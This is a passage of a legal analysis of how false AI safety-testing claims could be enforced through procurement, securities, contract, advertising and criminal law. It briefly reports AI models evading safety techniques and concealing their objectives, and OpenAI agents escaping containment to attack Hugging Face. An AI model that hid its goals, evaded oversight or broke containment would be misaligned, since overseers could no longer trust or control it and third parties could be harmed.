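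Suppose the hypothetical developer gives a reseller a signed statement in which it falsely claims to have completed the tests. The reseller believes the statement, includes it in its bid, and submits 12 invoices that appear accurate. The reseller probably lacks scienter, but the developer has caused false claims, much as eClinicalWorks allegedly did through the doctors who used its software. The case is weaker if the reseller copied the claim from the developer's website, because the developer could argue that it didn't know an agency would rely on it.

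GSA's terms may make the weaker version more common. According to *Legal 500*, the contractor that deals with the government can remain responsible for a model it doesn't control, and it can use subcontractors' attestations to show that it vetted them. But the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A cloud company reselling a model could run a licensed copy on its own servers without sending the developer any government data, and the clause would not then require it to pass those duties on to the developer, which ran the safety tests. Nvidia had argued for roughly this result. Its executive Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship", as quoted by FedScoop. That approach is sensible for data security but doesn't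 help with testing claims, because only the developer knows which tests it ran.

Vought concedes in his memo that when an agency buys through a third party, what it can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

### The same sentence at $10 million and at one dollar

If the false sentence helped win a $10 million contract with 12 invoices, the penalties would be about $172,000 to $343,000, the same as for the 12 software invoices in the earlier example. The rest of the liability would depend on what the government lost, which is hard to determine when it received a working model.

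The developer would argue that the loss is zero because the model did everything the agency needed. A court might instead measure the loss by the cost of the missing tests, say $200,000, or by the discount an honest seller would have had to offer, say 10%. If the agency would have refused to buy an incompletely tested model and the court gives no credit for the model's usefulness, the loss is the full price.

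| How the court measures the loss | Loss | Tripled loss | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model worked, so no loss | $0 | $0 | $0.17–0.34 million |
| Cost of the missing tests | $200,000 | $600,000 | $0.77–0.94 million |
| A 10% discount | $1 million | $3 million | $3.17–3.34 million |
| The whole price | $10 million | $30 million | $30.17–30.34 million |

The $200,000 and 10% figures are assumptions, but the spread between the rows is realistic. *Permenter* gives only limited support for the higher figures. The expert in that case could isolate a bonus tied to certification, but an AI contract usually has one price for the whole service, with no record of how much of it pays for safety testing.

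In 2025 GSA announced deals in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered agencies their AI products for a dollar or less. Suppose 40 agencies each pay the invented developer one dollar on one invoice. Three times the full $40 price is $120. Forty penalties add between about $572,000 and $1.14 million, so nearly all the liability comes from penalties.

Even that depends on how the sale was billed. If GSA paid for everyone on one invoice, there would be a single penalty of at most $28,619. A free licence might involve no claim for payment, in which case the Act would probably not apply. A judge might also find $1.14 million excessive for a $40 sale, although the penalties are meant to punish the lie as well as recover the money.

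This result is odd because a nearly free government-wide licence could expose far more agencies to a badly tested model than one $10 million contract would. It also gives employees less reason to come forward. A relator who pursued the 40-agency case alone would receive between about $143,000 and $343,000, compared with at least $7.5 million in the contract case if the court treated the whole $10 million as the loss. The calculation changes if a cheap licence leads to a full-price renewal and the same false sentence helps to win it.

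### No known case so far

No False Claims Act suit or settlement over an AI developer's safety-testing claims appears to have become public by November 2026. This is only moderate evidence that none exists, because relators file their complaints under seal. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission used other laws to bring the federal actions over exaggerated AI claims that O'Melveny cites.

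The nearest comparison is still cybersecurity. By late June 2026, the Justice Department had recovered more than $73.5 million in at least 15 cybersecurity settlements under the Act, an average of roughly $5 million, according to Mondaq's article on the Archer Daniels Midland case. O'Melveny expects AI cases to follow the same pattern. So do Fina and Suzor of the law firm Miller Shah, who call federal AI contracts a new frontier for whistleblower suits. Both firms have a commercial interest in predicting more litigation, but the legal route they describe does exist.

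### Should AI contracts require a safety certification?

Under the Energy Department's clause, a developer makes a statement about red teaming only if an official asks for one. An agency could instead require the developer to sign a certification with every bid and every new model, listing the tests it ran, the version it tested and the results. That would make a lie much easier to connect to a payment.

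There is a reasonable case for requiring certification. Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Certification would leave self-evaluation in place but make lying about it more expensive. It could also help honest vendors. O'Melveny points out that vague federal guidance leaves plaintiffs free to invent their own theories of proper AI use. A short list of required facts would give them less room to do so.

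Developers could be required to certify that they ran eight named tests on a named version without an agreed standard for AI safety, since whether they ran the tests is a matter of record. The lack of such a standard is the usual objection to certification, and it is a good reason not to make developers certify that a model is "safe". O'Melveny describes the risk-management guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as too high-level for a company to know what compliance should look like.

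Cost is a fair concern for small vendors, many of which build on models they did not train. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and to reduce compliance burdens it thought would fall disproportionately on some firms. A small firm cannot sensibly certify tests that another company ran. The developer should sign the certification, and the small firm should only have to pass it on. GSA would have to extend this one duty to developers that never handle government data.

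The objection that agencies will buy anyway is harder to answer. If officials collect certificates but never refuse a model over one, defendants will use that record to argue that the certificates were immaterial, and adding the word "material" to the form won't fix this. Agencies would have to delay or suspend a few purchases over missing tests before a court would believe that the tests affected payment. GSA's clause already lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. But GSA seems to be moving towards looser terms. After more than 75 comments on its June draft, it replaced a requirement that models be truthful with a promise of "reasonable efforts", which is much harder to prove false.

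A certification of completed tests would also not stop a developer from running only a few tests and accurately certifying them. To prevent such limited testing, an agency would have to specify a minimum set of tests, which would require the agreed standard that does not yet exist.

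## What can investors and business customers enforce?

A business that bought a model because of a false testing claim cannot ask for the triple damages available to the federal government. It can usually recover only its own financial loss, and its contract may cap even that. Investors are also limited to their losses, but unlike a government buyer, they can hold a company that sells shares to the public liable for an innocent mistake in its offering documents.

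### What investors have to prove

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. An investor who sues under it must prove that the statement was false or misleading and material, that the speaker acted with scienter (an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness), and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule covers private share sales as well as exchange trading, so it already applies when OpenAI raises money from private investors.

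A statement is material here if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Four missing biology tests might qualify if their discovery would delay a major release or drive away customers. Investors do not always need to have read the statement, because since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) courts have been able to presume that people who buy shares on an efficient market rely on the price, which reflects the company's public statements. An investor in a private funding round gets no such presumption and has to show that the claim influenced the decision to invest.

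Investors may be able to bring claims over a system card even if the developer wrote it for researchers. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that a drug company's advertisements in medical journals were not meant for investors, because analysts could use detailed technical claims to value the company's shares.

Scienter is usually the hardest element to prove. The investor has to show an intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. Since 1995, Congress has required the complaint to set out facts that support a "strong inference" of that state of mind, and investors normally have to do this before they can demand internal documents. Unlike relators, who often work inside the company, most shareholders are outsiders, so they might discover that four tests are missing but have no idea who knew.

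The investor must then show that the lie caused a loss, usually by proving that the share price fell because the truth came out. Under *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), having paid an inflated price is not enough.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much easier for investors to use. Before a company offers shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The company is liable if the statement contained a material misstatement or misleading omission when it took effect, even if everyone involved believed it was accurate. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. Most buyers do not have to prove that they relied on the misstatement or omission.

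However, Section 11 covers only the registration statement, so a false sentence in a system card counts only if the company repeats it there or makes the card part of the filing. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that buyers must also show that their own shares came from the registered offering. This is easy for those who bought directly from the underwriting banks, but it can be impossible for those who bought on an exchange where unregistered shares also trade.

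Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could raise this problem. The company sold about 980 million shares. But *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that existing holders could sell about 3.6 billion more before the usual restrictions expired, including some employee shares from the first day. Once those shares are trading, people who buy on Nasdaq may be unable to prove whether their shares came from the company or from existing holders.

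### When an opinion about testing is misleading

Developers often express safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe our testing is adequate". In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court explained when such an opinion can create liability. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later alleged that some of its arrangements with drug makers involved illegal kickbacks.

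Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court held that a sincere statement of belief is not false merely because the belief turns out to be wrong. It is false if the speaker does not hold the belief, and it can also contain a false statement of fact. A developer that writes "we believe our testing is adequate because we ran all eight tests" has made a false statement of fact if it did not run all eight.

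Finally, an opinion can mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would assume the company had made some meaningful inquiry. Investors who read "we believe our testing is adequate" would probably assume the developer had completed the tests on its own list. If it had run only four of the eight and didn't say so, the sentence could mislead them even if the chief executive sincerely thought four were enough.

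*Omnicare* does not require a company to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors sued a drug company for expressing confidence that its drug would be approved without revealing that the Food and Drug Administration had criticized the design of its trials. A federal appeals court ruled for the company, partly because sophisticated investors would expect such criticism during the approval process. A developer that ran all eight tests but did not mention one researcher's doubts about them would have a similar defence. Failing to disclose that tests never took place would be much harder to defend.

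### What Anthropic and SpaceX told investors

By December 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had published registration statements. SpaceX's became public in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and Anthropic's followed on 26 October. OpenAI had not published one, but The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that it may list as early as 2027.

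Much of what Anthropic told investors about safety testing was a warning. It said its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed".

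The filing also contained statements that investors could try to disprove. Anthropic said it had strict guardrails and trusted access programs designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But it added that there could be "no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). An investor would therefore find it difficult to sue merely because the guardrails failed. A suit alleging that Anthropic never built one of the safeguards it described would be much stronger.

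SpaceX's reported warnings about xAI concerned regulation more than testing. SpaceX named the EU's AI Act, California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act as sources of regulatory risk, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX also warned that investigations into sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, could lead to lawsuits and loss of access to some markets.

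These warnings protect a company because an investor will struggle to claim to have been misled about a risk that the company described. The protection is weaker if the risk has already come true. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it allegedly already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over the warning. The invented developer would face the same argument if it warned that it "may not have time to complete every test" after it had skipped four.

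Disclosure also makes it harder to turn broad criticism of a company into a securities case. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, joined a statement that contrasted the company's safety branding with its effort to build AI that improves itself (*Center for AI Safety's Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The criticism may be reasonable, but Anthropic discussed self-improving AI and its dangers in the filing, so an investor would struggle to show that it had hidden them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger "quite a lot", but that is a judgment about emphasis, and it would be hard to use it to prove in court that the filing was false.

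Shareholders cannot make up for this by voting, because Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1% of the vote through a special share, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets shareholders in a listed company of this type sue over that balance if together they own at least $2 million of its shares, or roughly 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price of about $97. But the law gives directors wide discretion, so a shareholder who sued them for spending too little on testing would probably lose.

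### Enforcement over false AI claims

The SEC's best-known cases about false AI claims concern what a product could do. In March 2024, two investment advisers settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Delphia paid $225,000 after claiming to use client data in an AI system that helped choose investments, a capability it did not have. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In both cases, the SEC relied on rules that protect an adviser's clients.

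Presto Automation was a publicly traded company that sold AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had not disclosed that another company supplied the technology it first deployed. The SEC also found that Presto had claimed its own version eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed a person's help. Presto settled, and the SEC imposed no penalty, partly because of the company's poor finances. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the private shopping company Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million for an app that supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers overseas had completed the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

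No SEC action or shareholder suit over a frontier developer's safety-testing claims appears to have become public by the end of November 2026. But the SEC can pursue companies over safety statements, as it did with Boeing. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing publicly said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that Boeing already knew an automated flight-control system posed a safety problem. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million, neither admitting nor denying the findings. The SEC does not have to show that any investor relied on a statement or lost money, and for some charges it has to prove only negligence.

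Private investors have a harder time. For example, Tesla shareholders alleged that the company had exaggerated the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in September 2024 but allowed them to amend it.

### What a business customer can get from its contract

A business customer can sue for breach of an express warranty, meaning a factual statement or promise about a product that forms part of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warranty". For sales of goods, this rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted. Access to a developer's model through an API, which connects the model to the customer's software, looks more like a service, so a court might apply ordinary contract law instead.

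The standard contract is usually the larger problem. Anthropic's commercial terms from 2025, for example, provided its services "as is" and "as available". They also excluded lost profits and limited damages to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Such contracts commonly state that they contain the entire agreement, which helps the developer argue that its system card was not part of it.

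A customer can make a testing claim easier to enforce by having it written into the signed contract, because a general disclaimer normally cannot cancel a specific promise in the same document. Large customers can negotiate this, but a small firm that accepts the terms online probably cannot.

A customer can also avoid the limits by proving fraud. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud. The state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a damages cap cannot protect a company from liability for willful injury, although a cap can still apply to an ordinary breach of contract. A customer who proves that the developer knew about the four missing tests could therefore recover more than one who proves only that the claim was false, though both would still have to show a loss.

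### Competitors and the Lanham Act

The Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a company sue a rival for false advertising without proving intent, but misled customers cannot use it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs whose sales or commercial reputation suffered, and explicitly excluded businesses that a supplier misled into buying an inferior product.

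A rival AI developer could have a strong case over the invented sentence. When an advertiser claims that tests prove something, some courts let a competitor win by showing that the tests do not prove it, as in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992), a case about motor oil. The rival would not have to show that the model was dangerous. It could ask a court to order the developer to stop making the claim and to pay the rival's lost profits.

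The developer might argue that a system card is a scientific report, not an advertisement. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to treat disputed conclusions in a scientific article as false advertising, but the plaintiff had not alleged that anyone made up the data. Claiming to have run tests that never took place is closer to making up data, so this defense would probably be weaker, especially if salespeople send the card to customers. Rivals may still hesitate to sue because they publish similar claims and would have to open their own testing records to scrutiny.

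### What the investor and the customer would recover

Suppose the invented developer sells 100 million shares at $80 and repeats its false sentence in the registration statement. The price rises to $90, then falls to $68 when a newspaper reveals the missing tests. Under Section 11, investors who bought at $80 and still hold their shares when they sue can claim $12 a share, or $1.2 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that the developer proves had another cause. Someone who paid $90 lost $22 a share but can claim only $12, because Section 11 damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. Under Rule 10b-5, that buyer might recover the full $22 but would have to prove scienter.

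Suppose a law firm pays the same developer $600,000 a year for a model that summarizes documents. The testing claim is in the signed contract, and the model has worked perfectly. If the firm can show that an incompletely tested model is worth 5% less, its loss is $30,000. Moving to another model might cost $200,000, but the contract may prevent the firm from recovering that expense.

Finally, suppose someone uses the model to help spread a disease that causes $5 billion of harm. The law firm's loss is still $30,000. The investors' losses may grow if the share price collapses, but any damages they won would leave the developer with less money to pay the people who became ill. Those people might sue for negligence, but that claim depends on how the developer behaved, regardless of what it said about testing. Even if they won, there might not be enough money to pay them. Nolan reports that Anthropic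 warned in its filing that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

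## What is a safety pledge worth when nobody pays for it?

Most people whom a badly tested model might harm have bought nothing from its developer and own no shares in it. Public pledges are one attempt to protect them. Since 2023, leading developers have made governments three sets of promises about testing their models and controlling the risks, and no government paid for them. Breaking such a pledge seldom gives anyone a right to sue. But a developer that lies to officials about its testing may commit a crime even if no money changes hands. A pledge can also become binding if the developer makes it in exchange for something it needs from the state.

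### What developers promised in 2023, 2024 and 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to conduct "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to report publicly on their safety evaluations. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, while the September version applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

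The hypothetical developer that ran four of its eight biology tests might not have broken this pledge, because it did some red-teaming and the pledge sets no minimum number of tests. Its false claim that it completed the tests is a separate wrong.

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess risks before deploying a frontier model, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, and the document provides for no inspector, penalty or court.

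On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its other title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text, which calls for four layers of control:

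- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

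The outside auditor is the most useful addition, because the 2023 and 2024 pledges left companies to judge whether their own controls worked. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could hire auditors who check different things, and both could truthfully report that they had complied.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* describes it as nonbinding. The signatories say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it, and that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

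### Why a broken pledge rarely supports a private lawsuit

Courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call "consideration". It does not have to be money. If a developer promises a hospital that it will run eight tests, and the hospital promises in return to try the model for six months, they probably have a contract.

The published pledges offer the companies nothing in return for their promises. The companies may have hoped to prevent regulation, but that benefit is not consideration unless the other side agrees to provide it. Even if a president had agreed to hold off on new rules, he could not have bound Congress, and any right to sue would normally have belonged to the government.

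Courts make an exception, called promissory estoppel, for some promises that people relied on to their detriment. The person who made the promise should have expected someone to rely on it, someone must actually have done so, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. For example, two newspapers promised anonymity to Dan Cohen, a political consultant in Minnesota, in return for documents about a candidate. They printed his name anyway, and he lost his job. In 1992 the state's Supreme Court let him keep $200,000 in damages because he had relied on their promise, even though the newspapers had made no contract with him.

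Suppose a county health department wants to use the invented developer's free model. It had planned to spend $50,000 on its own misuse tests, but it cancels them because the developer has publicly pledged to test every model before release. The department then learns that the developer did not test this model, and has to run the tests in a hurry for $80,000. This is about as strong as an estoppel claim over a public pledge can get, since the department can point to a decision, the reason for it and an extra cost of $30,000. The developer would reply that it made its pledge to the White House, and that a general promise of red-teaming is not a promise to run any particular test.

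Courts have been receptive to that kind of reply. General Motors obtained tax reductions from Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, after talking about the jobs at its Willow Run plant. It later decided to move the work to Texas, and a trial judge ordered it to stay. A state appeals court reversed the order in 1993, holding that the company had expressed hopes and expectations, as companies seeking tax relief usually do, but had never promised to keep the plant open. A member of the public who read a safety pledge in a press release has little chance of enforcing it, since even a township that had given up tax revenue could not enforce GM's assurances.

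Most people harmed by a model could not claim to have relied on a pledge. Someone who falls ill in an outbreak that a model helped cause, for example, has probably never heard of the Seoul commitments.

They might argue instead that the developer made its promise to the government for their benefit. An outsider can enforce a contract if the parties intended to give that person a right under it, but the pledges probably are not contracts. Even when there is a contract, members of the public usually lose. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken federal money to hire and train unemployed residents of East Los Angeles, and allegedly failed to do so. The residents sued for the wages they would have earned. California's Supreme Court dismissed their case because the contracts gave them no right to compensation, even though the program would have helped them.

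The Accord may lead to real contracts between developers and their auditors. But the developer would be the auditor's customer, and members of the public would still not be parties to the contract.

A pledge can be more useful in a negligence suit. An injured person could offer it as evidence that the developer itself considered certain tests a reasonable precaution. The developer could argue that it had promised more than ordinary care requires, so the pledge would not settle the case. But it might persuade a jury that the developer knew about the danger.

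### Lying to the government without taking its money

A false statement can be a crime even if nobody paid for it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum prison sentence is usually five years. The speaker need not be under oath, and the government need not have believed the statement or lost anything, as long as the statement could have influenced an official decision.

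The statute would fit the invented developer well if the developer sent its false sentence to a federal body evaluating the model. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department later renamed, test their models directly. A developer in that position might tell the federal testers that it had completed all eight biology tests, and they might rely on that lie in deciding not to repeat them.

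If the developer only posted the sentence on its website, prosecutors would struggle to connect it to any matter before an agency. The pledges would also be hard to prosecute, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company never meant to keep them.

Prosecutors can also charge people who conspire to obstruct an agency's work by deceit, again without showing that the government lost money. They charged Boeing with this in 2021. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the 737 MAX flight-control system at issue in the SEC's case, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 at the government's request, so Boeing was never convicted. The FAA had to approve the plane's training requirements, so the deception affected a specific official task. Federal officials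 have no comparable duty to approve an AI model before its release, so a developer that lies has less official work to obstruct.

Wire fraud carries a longer maximum sentence, usually 20 years, but it requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court considered whether the victim must also lose money. Stamatios Kousisis and his company, Alpha Painting, won contracts to work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. They claimed to be buying some supplies from a disadvantaged business, as the contracts required, but that business only passed paperwork along. Alpha did the painting to the state's satisfaction and made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

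The Court upheld the convictions. It held that someone who uses a material lie to obtain a contract can commit wire fraud even without intending to cause a financial loss. In the earlier example of a $10 million sale, a court that found no loss would award only the civil penalties, but under *Kousisis*, an executive who deliberately lied about the tests to win that contract could go to prison.

The ruling does not turn a bare pledge into fraud, because money or property must still be an object of the scheme. A developer that makes a false pledge to keep officials from regulating it is not trying to obtain property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court similarly held that a state's power to issue gambling licences is regulatory and that an unissued licence is not the state's property. But the wire fraud statute could apply if the developer repeats the false pledge to investors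 to raise money.

These criminal laws are also little help to people who want to enforce a pledge themselves, because only prosecutors can bring charges. Prosecutors may be reluctant to embarrass an administration that has just celebrated the pledge. The table compares a bare pledge with a certification that supports a claim under the False Claims Act.

| | Bare pledge | False Claims Act certification |
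|---|---|---|
| Who is deceived | The public, and perhaps officials who have no payment to approve | Officials who decide whether to pay |
| Measure of loss | Usually none that a court can calculate | The government's financial loss, tripled, plus a penalty for each claim |
| Who sues | Usually nobody, though the Federal Trade Commission arguably can | The Justice Department or a relator |
| Reward for informants | None under the pledge | Usually 15% to 30% of the recovery |
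| Access to documents | Whatever the developer publishes, unless an agency has the power to demand more | The Justice Department can demand documents before suing, and a relator can do so if the case survives early challenges |
| Effect of withdrawal | Usually ends the promise | Does not cancel liability for bills already sent |

The whistleblower reward and the access to documents may matter as much as the triple damages. An employee who knows about the missing tests has a financial reason to report a false certification but none to report a broken pledge. Outsiders who suspect a developer of breaking a pledge can often check only its own publications.

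### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

Wang and colleagues had to work with this kind of evidence when they examined the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming, and searched documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if its documents showed that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the full team resolved their disagreements.

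The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, having met 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. On testing, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, as would be expected of information that helps to sell them.

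The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 22.9% in one passage, but the companies' individual scores are consistent with 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators.

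A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some scores may also be too generous. Several companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images even though they made no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

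Vague wording made scoring difficult. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of the scores. Roughly half of the final scores were ones, so two people guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was respectable by comparison, but they still disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, and a judge enforcing the same wording would face the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and suggest that companies report progress after six months.

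The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour, because it has no comparison group of companies that never signed, and some signatories may have planned the same tests anyway. It is good evidence that the public could not verify many of the promises by the end of 2024, but much weaker evidence about what companies did in private.

### How OpenAI's restructuring made some promises binding

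OpenAI made its most enforceable safety promises in 2025 because it needed two state attorneys general to accept its restructuring. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and wanted to move its business into a public benefit corporation that could raise money more easily. State law makes attorneys general responsible for protecting charitable assets, so those of California and Delaware could have objected.

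In a memorandum signed on 27 October, OpenAI made a list of representations to the California Department of Justice (2025) about how it would govern itself, and in exchange the state agreed that it "shall not object to the Recapitalization". OpenAI paid no money for this promise, but an agreement not to use a legal power can be consideration. The state also wrote that it was relying on the representations, which OpenAI had asserted were "true and accurate in all material respects". With the public pledges, it was unclear whether there had been any exchange or reliance.

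The main safety provisions concern who makes decisions. The nonprofit keeps control of the new corporation and appoints its directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions for Delaware's decision not to object.

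The Superior Court in San Francisco decides any dispute between OpenAI and California over the memorandum. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot withdraw these promises by editing a web page. But the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking them. The state would probably ask the judge to order OpenAI to comply, because the harm would be hard to value in money. California also promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. If OpenAI had left any out, the state might have grounds to reopen the deal. But a court might refuse to undo a restructuring after investors have put in billions of dollars, because that would be a drastic remedy.

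Members of the public would have trouble enforcing the memorandum because it states that its terms apply only to the parties. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", but belonging to that group does not give a person the right to sue.

The agreement also covers less than the states' announcements might suggest. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized", but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to run any particular test. It allows the committee to stop a release but does not oblige it to. OpenAI would clearly break the agreement if it secretly took that authority away. Approving a model after four of eight biology tests probably would not be a breach, unless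 someone could prove that directors had put profits ahead of safety. A false testing claim would matter more if OpenAI made it directly to the state, because the company also agreed to meet regularly and provide timely information about its operations.

Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticized the restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to helping the committee, whose members serve part-time. It could not determine whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier containment failures before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

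A promise with a number and a deadline is much easier to check. OpenAI had agreed that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum but accepted that it met the requirement.

When California sued OpenAI that November, it relied on unfair competition and public nuisance and did not use the agreement as a separate ground. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the two companies that the restructuring left in place, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The choice of grounds makes sense because the unfair competition law provides penalties that the memorandum lacks, and the alleged failures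 in monitoring and containment do not clearly breach a promise about who sits on a committee.

The state kept its other legal rights when it signed, so the agreement does not prevent this suit and remains in force despite it. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, had asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's case. He could negotiate new terms or argue that OpenAI had withheld important facts, but he cannot cancel the agreement on his own just because he now wants stronger promises.

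## What can the Federal Trade Commission do about a false testing claim?

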